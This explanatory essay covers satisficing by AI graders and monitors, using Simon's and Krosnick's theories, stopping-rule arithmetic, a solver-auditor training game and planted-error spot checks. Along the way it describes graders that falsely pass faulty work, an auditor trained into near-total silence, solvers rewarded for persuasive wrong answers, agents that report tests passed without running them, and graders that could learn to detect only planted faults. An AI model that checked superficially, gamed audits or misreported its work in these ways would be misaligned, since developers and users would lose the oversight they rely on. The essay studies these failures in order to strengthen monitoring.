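# Satisficing by AI graders and overseers: why they stop checking too early, how to detect it and what raises their effort

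## What satisficing is, and what AI graders and monitors do

Satisficing means accepting the first option that is "good enough" instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they lack the time, information or computing power to compare everything. Survey researchers later used it to explain careless answers to questionnaires. It now matters for AI too, because AI models do much of the checking of other AI models. They grade answers, monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running software, searching or editing files) and supply the rewards that developers use to train new models. An AI overseer satisfices when it settles for a verdict that looks good enough, even though further checking it was capable of would have changed that verdict. Faulty work then passes into a benchmark score,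 a training signal or a running system. This is hard to notice because a verdict of "correct" looks the same whether the check was hasty or careful.

### Simon's theory of search and stopping

When Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), economists assumed that a decision maker knew all the alternatives, could work out where each would lead, and picked the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations when they make complex choices. He wanted a procedure that a decision maker with limited knowledge and ability could carry out.

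One of Simon's examples is the sale of a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, which psychologists would call his aspiration level. Simon gives each outcome *s* a value *V(s)* of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before the next arrives, so he takes the first satisfactory one. Simon gave several defenses of scoring $16,000 and $25,000 the same, even though anyone would prefer the larger sum. The simplest is that the seller may never have both offers at once.

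The aspiration level rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A more persistent searcher keeps the same aspiration level when offers are scarce and widens the search instead.

In an appendix, Simon worked out what a perfectly informed seller would do. Each day's acceptance price should equal the average price he can expect if he refuses today and sets his prices optimally from tomorrow on. Calculating this requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. The ordinary seller lacks this knowledge, so he starts high, watches what offers come in and adjusts. Both sellers have a stopping rule, a condition under which they end the search, but only the informed seller can show that his is the best.

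The 1955 paper uses the term "satisfactory" alternatives. The verb "satisfice" appeared in a companion paper in 1956. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described the two papers together as a theory of search and satisficing, in which decision makers stop searching once they find an alternative that meets their aspiration level.

Satisficing can be a reasonable strategy. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations, and that a player looking for a clearly good move could get by with examining fewer than 100. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of work on the subject and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the decision maker knows all the options and their probabilities, but can do better when nobody can determine the optimal action.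 An overseer that stops before checking everything may therefore be acting sensibly, but stopping early becomes a problem when the skipped checks would have reversed the verdict.

A grader has few verdicts to choose from and often a great deal of evidence to look through, so the most relevant part of Simon's paper is on gathering information, where the decision maker must also decide how far to investigate. The analogy is imperfect because the seller can see that an offer of $16,000 is above $15,000, while a grader that stops early cannot see whether its verdict is right. The grader's threshold applies to how right the verdict looks when nothing has contradicted it so far.

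### Krosnick's theory of survey answers

People filling in questionnaires are in much the same position. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that some respondents give a merely satisfactory answer when the best answer would take substantial mental effort. His fuller restatement in *Survey Research* (1999) starts from four steps in answering a question well. Respondents must understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the answers on offer.

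Suppose a survey asks how often someone saw a doctor last year. A careful respondent decides whether a dentist counts, recalls the visits, adds them up and picks the matching box. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly, for example by answering "two" as soon as two visits come to mind. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips recall and judgment and ticks a box that will seem reasonable to whoever reads it, perhaps taking a hint from the wording of the question. Krosnick treats careful answering and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum. A respondent who reads down a list of answers and stops at the first acceptable one, like Simon's house seller, falls somewhere between them.

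Three conditions govern how likely this is: the difficulty of the task, the respondent's ability, and the respondent's motivation to do it well. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, give Krosnick's formula as

p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / [a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation)]

where the *a* terms are weights. It is better read as a statement about how the conditions combine than as a way of computing a probability, since nothing in it keeps the result below 1. Ability and motivation multiply, so a loss of motivation should do more damage when ability is already low. Halve both and the ratio quadruples.

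Roberts and colleagues examined 141 studies that used satisficing theory. Most of the studies that measured difficulty, ability or motivation found an effect of that condition, but fewer tested whether the conditions interact, and fewer still found that they do. *Satisficing*, an early survey study, found more of the behavior among people with less cognitive sophistication but no more among people who cared little about the topic, which doesn't fit the theory's claim about motivation. Roberts and colleagues also noticed that when a study came out negative, researchers tended to conclude that nobody had been satisficing in that setting, and rarely that the theory was wrong. Anyone who explains an AI grader's mistakes by early stopping could do the same, so it is useful to have a test that could show the explanation is wrong.

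Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, applied the survey theory to AI models that label texts for social scientists. Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1, now an old model family, sort 816 biomedical papers by type of contribution, then changed the order of the options or reversed the question. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. This is a clear sign of unreliable labels but weaker evidence of satisficing, because Li limited each answer to a single token (a word or word fragment), so the models could not work through the four steps in writing even if they otherwise would have.

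Difficulty and ability have fairly obvious counterparts in an AI model, but motivation does not. One can describe where a grader stopped without knowing why it stopped or whether it has any reason to save effort.

### Three kinds of AI overseer

The most common kind is an AI grader that reads an answer and returns a score. Researchers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function, *ŷ = J(x, C)*, where *x* is the work under evaluation, *C* is any material supplied with it, such as a marking scheme or a reference answer, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The grader's only information about the case comes from *x*, *C* and its training. In the simplest version, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes as standard, the grader produces one score token, and the most probable token becomes the grade. As a result, complex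 solutions of different quality often get the same score. Other graders write out their reasoning first, within a reasoning budget that limits how much text they can generate before the verdict.

Developers use graders of this kind to compare models on benchmarks, filter machine-written training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and shifts toward whatever scores well. You and colleagues attribute the spread of these graders to the fact that human marking is slow and expensive, while a model can quickly apply the same instructions to any number of answers.

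An evidence-gathering grader can open files, run code, search the web or operate software before it gives a verdict. You et al. describe this process as a loop. At each turn, the grader takes an action based on its findings so far and adds the result to them. The evaluation ends at some turn *T*, and the grader bases its verdict on the findings. *T* may be fixed in advance or left to the grader. If the grader decides when to stop, the stopping rule is part of its behavior, and anyone with the log can see which files it opened and which it didn't.

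Such graders suit work whose quality can't be judged from the text alone, such as a software repair that has to run, a medical report whose doses have to match current guidance, or an agent's claim to have updated a database. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies their use in screening candidate solutions to hard scientific problems before human experts spend time on them. Correct solutions are rare there, so the worst mistake is a false alarm, in which the grader flags sound work and the experts never see it. A false pass, in which the grader accepts faulty work, wastes some of an expert's time. False passes matter more when the verdict is a training reward, because they reward the model for the fault.

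A monitor reads another AI agent's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct or failure. It runs in deployment, while the agent does real work, and can act before the damage is done. For instance, the verifier in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) judges an agent's proposed actions before they run. A monitor may have no marking scheme that lists what could go wrong, and a long record may contain one bad action among hundreds of ordinary ones. Some monitors can also open files or query systems and, like evidence-gathering graders, choose when to stop looking.

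### One grading job, step by step

Suppose a grader has to mark whether an answer is correct. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 6 nor 10.

1. We want the numbers that are divisible by neither 6 nor 10.
2. Count the numbers divisible by at least one of them, and subtract from 1,000.
3. To do that, add the multiples of 6 to the multiples of 10 and subtract the overlap, which we have counted twice.
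4. There are 166 multiples of 6.
5. There are 100 multiples of 10.
6. The overlap consists of numbers divisible by both 6 and 10.
7. These are the multiples of 60.
8. There are 16 of them.
9. So 166 + 100 − 16 = 250 numbers are divisible by 6 or 10.
10. The answer is 1,000 − 250 = 750.

Step 7 is wrong, because 30 is divisible by both 6 and 10 but is not a multiple of 60. The overlap is the 33 multiples of 30, so the right answer is 767. Steps 8 to 10 follow correctly from the mistake and produce a round number.

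A grader can satisfice at any of Krosnick's four stages. In understanding the task, it may think it only has to judge whether the method is sensible, which it is. In gathering evidence, it may check steps 1 to 6, find no errors and trust the rest. Or it may check every line, but only against the line before, so step 7 passes because 6 times 10 is 60, and step 8 passes because 1,000 divided by 60 is a little over 16. In forming a judgment, it may notice something odd about step 7 but weigh this against nine good steps without trying a single number. In responding, it may have found the error but still give nine marks out of ten on a scale where anything above seven is a pass. More checking would not help this last grader, because its mistake is in how it turns what it found into a score.

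In strong satisficing, the grader sees an orderly solution, a familiar method and a definite final answer, and returns "correct" without recalculating anything.

Stopping early is also much riskier when the verdict is "correct" than when it is "incorrect". A grader that finds the mistake in step 7 can stop there and answer "incorrect", because one real error is enough, but "correct" depends on all ten steps. A grader that checks the steps in order and stops before the seventh will pass this solution every time. If it checks *k* of the ten steps at random and always recognizes the error when it checks step 7, it will pass the solution with probability 1 − *k*/10, which is 40% after six checks. A grader can also raise false alarms by misreading a sound step or inventing a requirement, but skipping steps tends to produce false passes.

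### Three causes of a false pass, and a test to separate them

A false pass on the divisibility problem would not show by itself that the grader had satisficed. It may have been unable to find the error, it may not have had the evidence, or it may have had both the evidence and the ability and not looked. For a single planted error (a known fault that an experimenter inserts to see whether a grader finds it), the three combine like this:

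catch rate = *e* × *c* × *d*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the grader can access the decisive evidence, *c* is the share of those cases in which it examines the faulty spot, and *d* is the share of those in which it then recognizes the fault. Satisficing lowers *c*. Suppose two graders both have the whole solution. One examines the faulty step 60% of the time and recognizes the error in 90% of those cases, while the other examines it 90% of the time and recognizes the error in 60% of those cases. Each catches 54% of the errors, so their scores don't show which one examines the faulty step more often.

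Inability, one of the three causes, means that more effort would not have produced the answer. For example, a small model may not know how to find the common multiples of 6 and 10, in which case spending longer on step 7 would not help. Inability is a little hard to separate from satisficing because Krosnick's theory lists low ability as one of the conditions for satisficing. A respondent who finds a question hard may give up on it when some effort would have produced the answer, and this is satisficing because the respondent had ability they did not use.

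Graders often lack evidence when they review an agent's work. You et al. note that a grader limited to supplied text cannot see workspace files, database records, live web pages or the results of running code. If an agent reports that all tests passed but never ran them, a grader that has only the report cannot discover this by rereading it. When a grader that can gather evidence wrongly passes the same report, the cause is different, because it could have run the tests itself.

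A grader that cannot fetch anything can still answer that it does not know. The grading prompt in *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) counts a requirement as met only on concrete evidence and treats anything missing or ambiguous as "unknown". The software around the grader enforces this rule by changing any verdict without valid evidence to "unknown". Such enforcement seems to be needed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave graders fact-checking tasks in which the permitted verdicts included "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". On 150 claims with material evidence on both sides, four current models still chose one side in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, and they overcommitted at a comparable rate when the evidence was insufficient. So a false pass on missing evidence can also involve failing to notice or report that something is missing.

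Unused ability is the hardest cause to establish because the same mistakes can have other causes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined the mistakes of leading models that graded agents' work against lists of criteria. In one of the two main patterns, graders treated fragmentary evidence as if it met a whole criterion. Stopping early could produce this mistake, but so could misunderstanding the criterion. In the other pattern, graders added requirements that nobody had set, which early stopping does not explain. Three of the best graders also made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This suggests that most of the missed items were not too hard for current models in general, but a comparison between models cannot show whether the particular model that missed an item could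 have judged it correctly.

To tell whether a grader could have caught an error it missed, one has to keep the grader and the error fixed and change only the instructions, the cues or the budget. If the grader then catches the error, it already had the ability. Suppose the two imaginary graders above are told to examine every step, and they do. The first one's catch rate rises from 54% to 90%, but the second one's rises only to 60%, which reveals the difference between them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses this design. Adding a label that called a reference record unverified or incomplete was enough to bring three of four graders most of the way back to the performance they had without the record, including their false alarms.

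The comparison needs sound work as well as faulty work, because a grader that marks everything "incorrect" catches every planted error. A real gain in checking should raise the catch rate without a matching rise in false alarms. The new instruction can tell the grader to "check every step", but not to "look again at step 7", which gives away part of the answer. Graders also vary from one run to the next, so a single changed verdict is very weak evidence of better checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* drew 64 verdicts for each problem and solution in one of its analyses.

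Results from changing a grader's token budget can be hard to interpret, because the text a model writes before its verdict is part of its reasoning. A grader whose developer allows it one token may be unable to check ten steps. If it succeeds when allowed a thousand, the limit caused the original failure. A grader that is allowed a thousand tokens, uses fifty and misses the error is much more likely to be satisficing.

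When a higher reasoning setting doesn't improve a verifier's accuracy, it is hard to tell why. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a verifier at its highest reasoning setting and at the lowest the system would accept. AUC is the probability that the verifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty case as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. As the length of the material to be checked rose from 1 to 8, AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.662 at the highest setting and from 0.987 to 0.652 at the lowest. The extra reasoning seems to have helped very little, but the two runs were 13 days apart, and the model may have changed between them. A higher setting also doesn't guarantee that the verifier used the extra reasoning to examine more of the actions. The long cases may have been too hard for this verifier, or it may have left the same things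 unexamined at both settings.

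## Theory: when it pays an overseer to stop checking

People satisfice because searching takes time and thinking is tiring. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so if it stops checking early, the cause must be how developers trained it or how they run it.

### What checking can cost a model

Training can discourage long answers. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, learn largely by reinforcement, and researchers often subtract a length penalty from the reward to save computing power. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys these penalties, some of which are smaller for difficult questions. In *Leash* (2025), an adaptive penalty cut the average response from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, and the count of expressions such as "recheck" and "re-evaluate" fell from 9.38 to 3.62. Both fell by a little over 60%, so the penalty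 seems to have reduced rechecking about as much as the rest of the response.

A fixed token limit can be harsher. The training scheme in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives −1 to any response over the limit, which is worse than the score for a wrong answer of acceptable length. A model therefore scores higher if it guesses within the limit than if it exceeds the limit to finish a careful check.

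Training usually rewards only the final answer, too. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Position*. The model writes its working and an answer, a separate program checks the answer, and training makes correct answers more likely whether or not the working is sound. A grader trained this way earns the same reward for a verdict whether it recalculates every step or only glances at the solution. If 90% of its training examples are sound, it can be right 90% of the time by always answering "correct", and a length penalty would favour that strategy even more.

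Models may also have learned to stop checking early from human text. Book reviews, marked homework and code approvals tend to record a verdict but few of the checks behind it, and some of their writers were satisficing. This explanation is the most speculative of the four, because it is hard to remove the habit from the training text and see what changes. The evidence for the other three is also indirect, because the length-penalty experiments trained models to solve problems, and what those models learned may not carry over to grading.

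The people who run graders have their own reasons to limit checking. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), agents at higher effort settings used far more tokens on tasks they could already solve at a low setting, with no gain on those tasks. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI models that verify citations and found that giving them tools multiplied the cost by two to five without a proportional gain. An operator who sees such figures will probably lower the effort setting, and the model will then check less for reasons unrelated to its training.

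### Do models find thinking costly?

Some evidence does seem to show a human-like cost of effort. A study by de Varda and colleagues, reported by MIT News, found that the problems that require the most processing from reasoning models also take people the most time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and human response times as 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across seven tasks.

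Hu and Wang also summarize the objections. Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning setting of the open model GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long workings for problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They concluded that it may have learned to be wordy in certain patterns. Other critics noted that the written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation, and that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming that people and models distribute effort similarly, which doesn't require the same mechanism.

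Hu and Wang ran two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human times across tasks was about 0.89 at every level. They concluded that the effort setting limits how much a model reasons, while training fixes how it distributes that reasoning among problems. The evidence is rather weak, because the setting barely changed the amount of text on some tasks, so little change in the correlation would be expected anyway. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. But if they are right, a grader follows a policy it learned in training rather than deciding how much checking each case deserves.

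Reasoning models differ from people when they make mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. People spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, as they would if they had stopped trying, while reasoning models used more tokens on theirs. A model's mistakes therefore don't look like a bored respondent's, although a grader could still write at length about other steps without examining the faulty one. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that reasoning length tracked the complexity of mazes only when the mazes resembled those in the training data. Kambhampati and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop treating reasoning text as a record of thinking or its length as a measure of effort.

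Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. A cost of checking can be defined similarly, as anything in training or operation that makes a model check less, whether or not the model feels reluctance or effort.

### How many clean checks are enough

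A grader checks a solution with *n* steps. With probability *p*, the solution contains a fault, which is equally likely to be in any step. Checking a step always reveals any fault in it and never raises a false alarm.

After *k* clean checks, a fault can only be in the remaining *n* − *k* steps. The probability that there is a fault and that it lies in one of those steps is *p*(1 − *k*/*n*). The probability of getting *k* clean checks at all, either because the work is sound or because the fault is elsewhere, is 1 − *pk*/*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives

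P(fault | *k* clean checks) = *p*(1 − *k*/*n*) / (1 − *pk*/*n*)

Suppose the grader passes the work as soon as this probability is 6% or less. With ten steps and *p* = 10%, the probability is 6.25% after four clean checks and 5.3% after five, so the grader stops after five. It gives the right verdict on 95% of all solutions but misses half the faults. At *p* = 40%, the probability is still 6.25% after nine clean checks, so the grader must check all ten steps.

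| Share of solutions with a fault | Clean checks before a pass | Right verdicts | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 5 | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 8 | 96% | 20% |
| 40% | 10 | 100% | 0% |

Under the same stopping rule, the grader checks nothing in the first row and every step in the last. This difference hardly shows in accuracy, and the grader that checks nothing is right exactly as often as the one that checks half the steps.

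The 6% threshold is an aspiration level, like the house seller's $15,000, and isn't the result of weighing costs. Suppose each check has a fixed cost and each false pass does a fixed amount of damage. After *k* clean checks, the chance that the next one finds the fault is *p*/(*n* − *pk*). This chance rises with each clean check because a fault has fewer places left to be. At *p* = 10%, it goes from 1% for the first check to 1.1% for the tenth. So if the first check is worth its cost, all the later ones are too, and the best policy is to check either everything or nothing. At *p* = 10%, checking everything is better if a false pass does more than about 96 times as much damage as one check costs. At *p* = 40%, the figure is about 21. Stopping after five clean checks is never the best policy in this model.

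Stopping partway does make sense if later checks cost more or are less likely to find anything, and both are realistic. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that agents' costs rose partly because longer runs repeatedly process a growing history. Later checks are also less likely to find anything if the grader starts with the most suspicious steps.

Designers can also write a stopping rule. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes a method that adds graders to a panel until the next one would improve it too little. On a set of programming problems, the method first added a program that runs tests. The AI graders could not improve on its results, so the method stopped there. On LLMBar, a benchmark for graders, a stricter stopping setting cut the average number of calls from 3.46 to 2.62, while accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 73.0%. VeriCUA, an evidence-gathering grader,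 instead learns when to stop.

If checks are imperfect and the grader recognizes a fault only with probability *d* when it examines the right step, *k*/*n* becomes *dk*/*n* in both places in the formula. With *d* = 60% and *p* = 40%, the probability of a fault is still 21% after all ten checks find nothing. If the grader would miss the same faults again, another pass may not help, and the grader should probably report that it is unsure. With *p* = 10%, a grader that wrongly treats its checks as perfect stops after five and misses 70% of the faults. Overconfidence can therefore cause early stopping even if checking takes no effort.

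By the formula, checking can be worthwhile even when most checks find nothing. In the ten-step example with *p* = 10%, the first check finds nothing 99% of the time, but checking is still worthwhile if a false pass is damaging enough. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the moments when reasoning models rechecked their own mathematics, and found that 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed what the model already had. That rate does not by itself show that the rechecks were wasteful. The paper's second experiment is better evidence of waste, because suppressing rechecks that past experience marked as unnecessary saved up to 20.3% of tokens without reducing accuracy. Even so, a model rechecking a step it has already worked through is different from a grader examining someone else's step for the first time.

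### Why a pass needs more checking than a fail

As in the divisibility problem, one error is enough to fail an answer, but passing it depends on every step being correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) turns this asymmetry into a formal protocol for a person checking a claim with an AI model's help. The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check, but accepts it only once the accumulated evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the evidence must reach 20. If a false claim would pass each check at most half the time, each passed check doubles the evidence, so the reviewer needs five passed checks.

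Rejecting at the first failure means rejecting some true claims, because the model may give a poor answer or the reviewer may make a mistake. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly failing sound work, a grader that makes ten independent checks will reject 9.6% of sound solutions. More checking therefore reduces false passes but causes more false alarms.

False flags are the biggest problem when faults are rare. If a grader catches 90% of faulty work and wrongly flags 10% of sound work, half of its flags are correct when 10% of the work is faulty, but only about 8% are correct when 1% is faulty. *HALLMARK* reaches a similar conclusion about citations, finding that AI verification is worthwhile mainly where faults are common or where people review the flags afterward.

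The stopping formula doesn't cover omissions well, because a grader can examine every step that is there and still not notice that one is missing. If an answer key includes a wrong answer, a grader can point to it, but if the key leaves out a right answer, the grader has to think of it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error and found that models detected the wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as the omissions.

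More reasoning may not help with this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that splitting the grader's job into two stages improved results on omissions in clinical notes. The two-stage grader detected 31.2% of omissions with no written reasoning and 25.0% with a medium amount, and the false alarm rate was 9.4% in both cases. The comparison used only 38 pairs of notes, so the gap could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that extra reasoning caused the improvement seen with two stages.

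### The solver-auditor game

The analysis so far holds *p* fixed. When developers train the solver and its overseer together, the overseer's checking changes how often the solver is wrong, which in turn changes how worthwhile checking is. Agarwal and colleagues model this as a game between a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. The game belongs to a tradition in economics that treats crime and law enforcement as responses to incentives.

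The solver gives a good answer with probability *p*<sub>align</sub>. An auditor that audits a bad answer earns *r*<sub>catch</sub>. If the answer was good, it loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for a false alarm. Each audit costs *r*<sub>audit</sub> either way. The expected gain from an audit is therefore

*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub> − *p*<sub>align</sub>(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

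With a reward of 1 for a catch and penalties of 0.1 for an audit and 0.5 for a false alarm, this is 0.9 − 1.5*p*<sub>align</sub>, which turns negative once the solver is right more than 60% of the time. Above that threshold, training pushes the auditor toward silence, even though up to 40% of the answers are still wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the solver gains an extra reward, Ω, from a bad answer, because ordinary training can reward answers that are persuasive but wrong. If an audit catches the bad answer, the solver receives *r*<sub>M</sub> instead of the usual *r*<sub>A</sub>. The solver gets more reward from good answers when the probability of an audit times *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is greater than Ω. If Ω is 0.2 and being caught reduces the solver's reward by 1, the auditor has to audit more than 20% of answers to deter bad ones.

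There is no stable pair of fixed habits here. If the auditor always audits, the solver learns to behave, and then auditing no longer pays. Once the auditor stops, bad answers pay again, and their return makes auditing worthwhile. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts at random with just the probability that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

*p*<sub>align</sub> = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

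*p*<sub>audit</sub> = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

In the example, the solver is right 60% of the time and the auditor audits 20% of answers. Doubling the solver's penalty cuts auditing to 10%, because fewer audits are enough to deter it. The solver is still right 60% of the time, since that rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. To get better answers in equilibrium, the developer has to make auditing more attractive to the auditor. For example, lowering the auditor's loss from a false alarm from 0.5 to 0.125 raises *p*<sub>align</sub> to 80%.

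These numbers are not reliable predictions. Agarwal and colleagues note that learning systems may circle such an equilibrium without settling on it. When people played the game in the laboratory, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. The simple model also assumes that the auditor decides whether to audit before looking at the answer, so it better describes choosing which answers to send for review than reading one carefully.

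### What happened when researchers trained both models

Agarwal and colleagues then trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the problem and the program, and either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or flagged nothing. The researchers ran the program and the test to see which model was right.

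They scored each outcome by how desirable it would be to a developer: 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a caught fault, 0.1 for a refusal by the solver, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected fault. These scores were separate from the rewards used in training. Over 80 rounds, an automatic controller chose among eight sets of training rewards, favoring those that had recently led to good scores. The baselines were a fixed set of detailed rewards, a fixed set of simple right-or-wrong rewards, and a solver that trained alone. All had the same number of training steps.

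With changing rewards, the share of wrong programs among all the solver's responses fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while the three baselines ended at 59.8% to 62.2%. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. The refusals were fairly selective. When forced to answer the problems it had declined, the solver failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it again submitted fewer wrong programs than the baselines. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the right-or-wrong baseline and scored lower overall than the untrained model.

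The result most relevant to early stopping is that, partway through training, the auditor in the baseline with fixed detailed rewards was declining to flag anything 99.7% of the time. According to Agarwal and colleagues' theory, this happened because the solver improved and correct programs became common, so auditing was no longer worthwhile.

The auditor may have gone silent because it was bad at writing tests, rather than because there were too few faults to find. About 60% of that solver's responses to the held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training. Those rewards deducted 2 for an invalid test, 1 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a test that missed the fault, but nothing for staying silent about a faulty program. An auditor that caught the fault in 30% of its attempts, missed it in 50% and wrote an invalid test in 20% would earn less on average by writing tests than by staying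 silent, even if every program were faulty.

The experiment was also limited to one training run per method, one small model and tasks where a computer can establish the right answer. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers raised the score fairly steadily, but auditors from later than round 22 brought no further gain on average. The evidence that changing rewards make a solver more careful is therefore better than the evidence that they make an auditor check more.

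### Keeping a monitor honest with planted violations

Rewarding an auditor for catching errors becomes less effective as errors become rarer. Agarwal and colleagues propose, but do not test, a partial remedy in which a judge secretly reviews a random share of the answers the auditor did not flag. Suppose the judge reviews 10% of them, and the auditor receives a penalty of 5 for each exposed miss. The expected penalty for not flagging a bad answer is then 0.5 (10% of 5). In the earlier example, this would make auditing worthwhile until the solver was right 70% of the time, up from 60%. To keep auditing worthwhile until the solver was right 99% of the time, the expected penalty would have to rise to 58.5.

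The economist David Rahman suggests creating faults on purpose when there are too few. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), he gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. A bonus for reporting mismatches would lead Bob to report them without counting. A flat wage would remove his reason to lie but give him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, which means he has to count to be sure of his wage.

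Rahman works this out for a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, who can save effort worth 1 by resting. The employer secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson earns 1/μ if he correctly reports work and 1/(1 − μ) if he correctly reports shirking. If he watches, he can expect to earn μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2. If he rests and always gives the same report, he can expect to earn 1 and saves effort worth 1, which also totals 2. Slightly higher pay therefore makes watching better than resting.

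Rahman's general theorem covers any number of people with finitely many possible actions. It gives the condition for "virtual enforcement", the use of incentives to bring behavior as close as one likes to a desired pattern. This is possible whatever the people's preferences if and only if each way of disobeying the pattern can be detected by some behavior, even if that behavior is only occasional. The theorem doesn't require an endless chain of monitors watching monitors, because the employer can use pay to discourage any departure from a monitor's instructions that changes the reports. A departure that never changes the reports detects the workers' disobedience just as well as following instructions would, so nobody needs to prevent it. The published version is Rahman (2012).

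The scheme works only if the employer can commit to the payments and Robinson doesn't know what Friday was told, so it fails if Friday tells him. The payments may also have to be very large. If Friday shirks on instruction only 1% of the time, a correct report of shirking has to pay 100. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies chains of selfish monitors in which neighbors can strike corrupt bargains to avoid punishment. It concludes that nobody monitors the monitors when rewards and punishments are bounded.

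For an AI grader, a planted error plays the role of taking money from the till. The developer knows the correct verdict and can reward the grader for giving it, so passing everything is no longer a safe strategy. Airport security and online labor platforms already use such spot checks. A developer can also plant errors as often as training requires, which avoids Rahman's enormous payments. Secrecy is harder to guarantee, because if planted errors look different from natural ones, a grader can learn to search only for the planted kind. This has much the same effect as Friday telling Robinson his instructions.

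### Where a grader would get its odds

The stopping formula requires an estimate of *p*, which a real grader may not have. A grader usually judges each case separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Unless the prompt includes information about how common faults are, any estimate has to come from the case itself or from training. A grader trained on mostly sound work could therefore keep checking lightly after the work gets worse. Similarly, an auditor in the solver-auditor game can respond to a more reliable solver only while training continues or if it sees a record of past results.

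The mathematics cannot show whether graders behave this way. A grader that misses half the faults may be following something like the 6% rule, or it may be examining every step and recognizing only half the faults. Making faults rarer would distinguish the two, because only the grader following the rule would check less.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, ran a related but weaker test. Three small models repeatedly called a software tool that failed at rates from 20% down to 0.01%. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28.4 words, when 5% of calls failed, and were 17 to 19 words long at the three lowest rates. Mao took the idea from research on human vigilance but does not claim that the same mechanism operates in models. The experiment also measured how much the models wrote when prompted to explain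 a failure, which is weak evidence of whether they would have looked for one. A closer test would give a grader the same faulty solution after a run of mostly sound work and after a run of mostly faulty work, and record which steps it examined each time.

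## How survey researchers detect respondents who are not trying

Survey researchers usually can't see whether someone read a question before answering it. They have the answers and, in an online survey, the time each one took, so they look for patterns that a careful respondent would be unlikely to produce. Measuring an AI grader's effort poses a similar problem, and anyone attempting it can learn from where this method has worked and failed.

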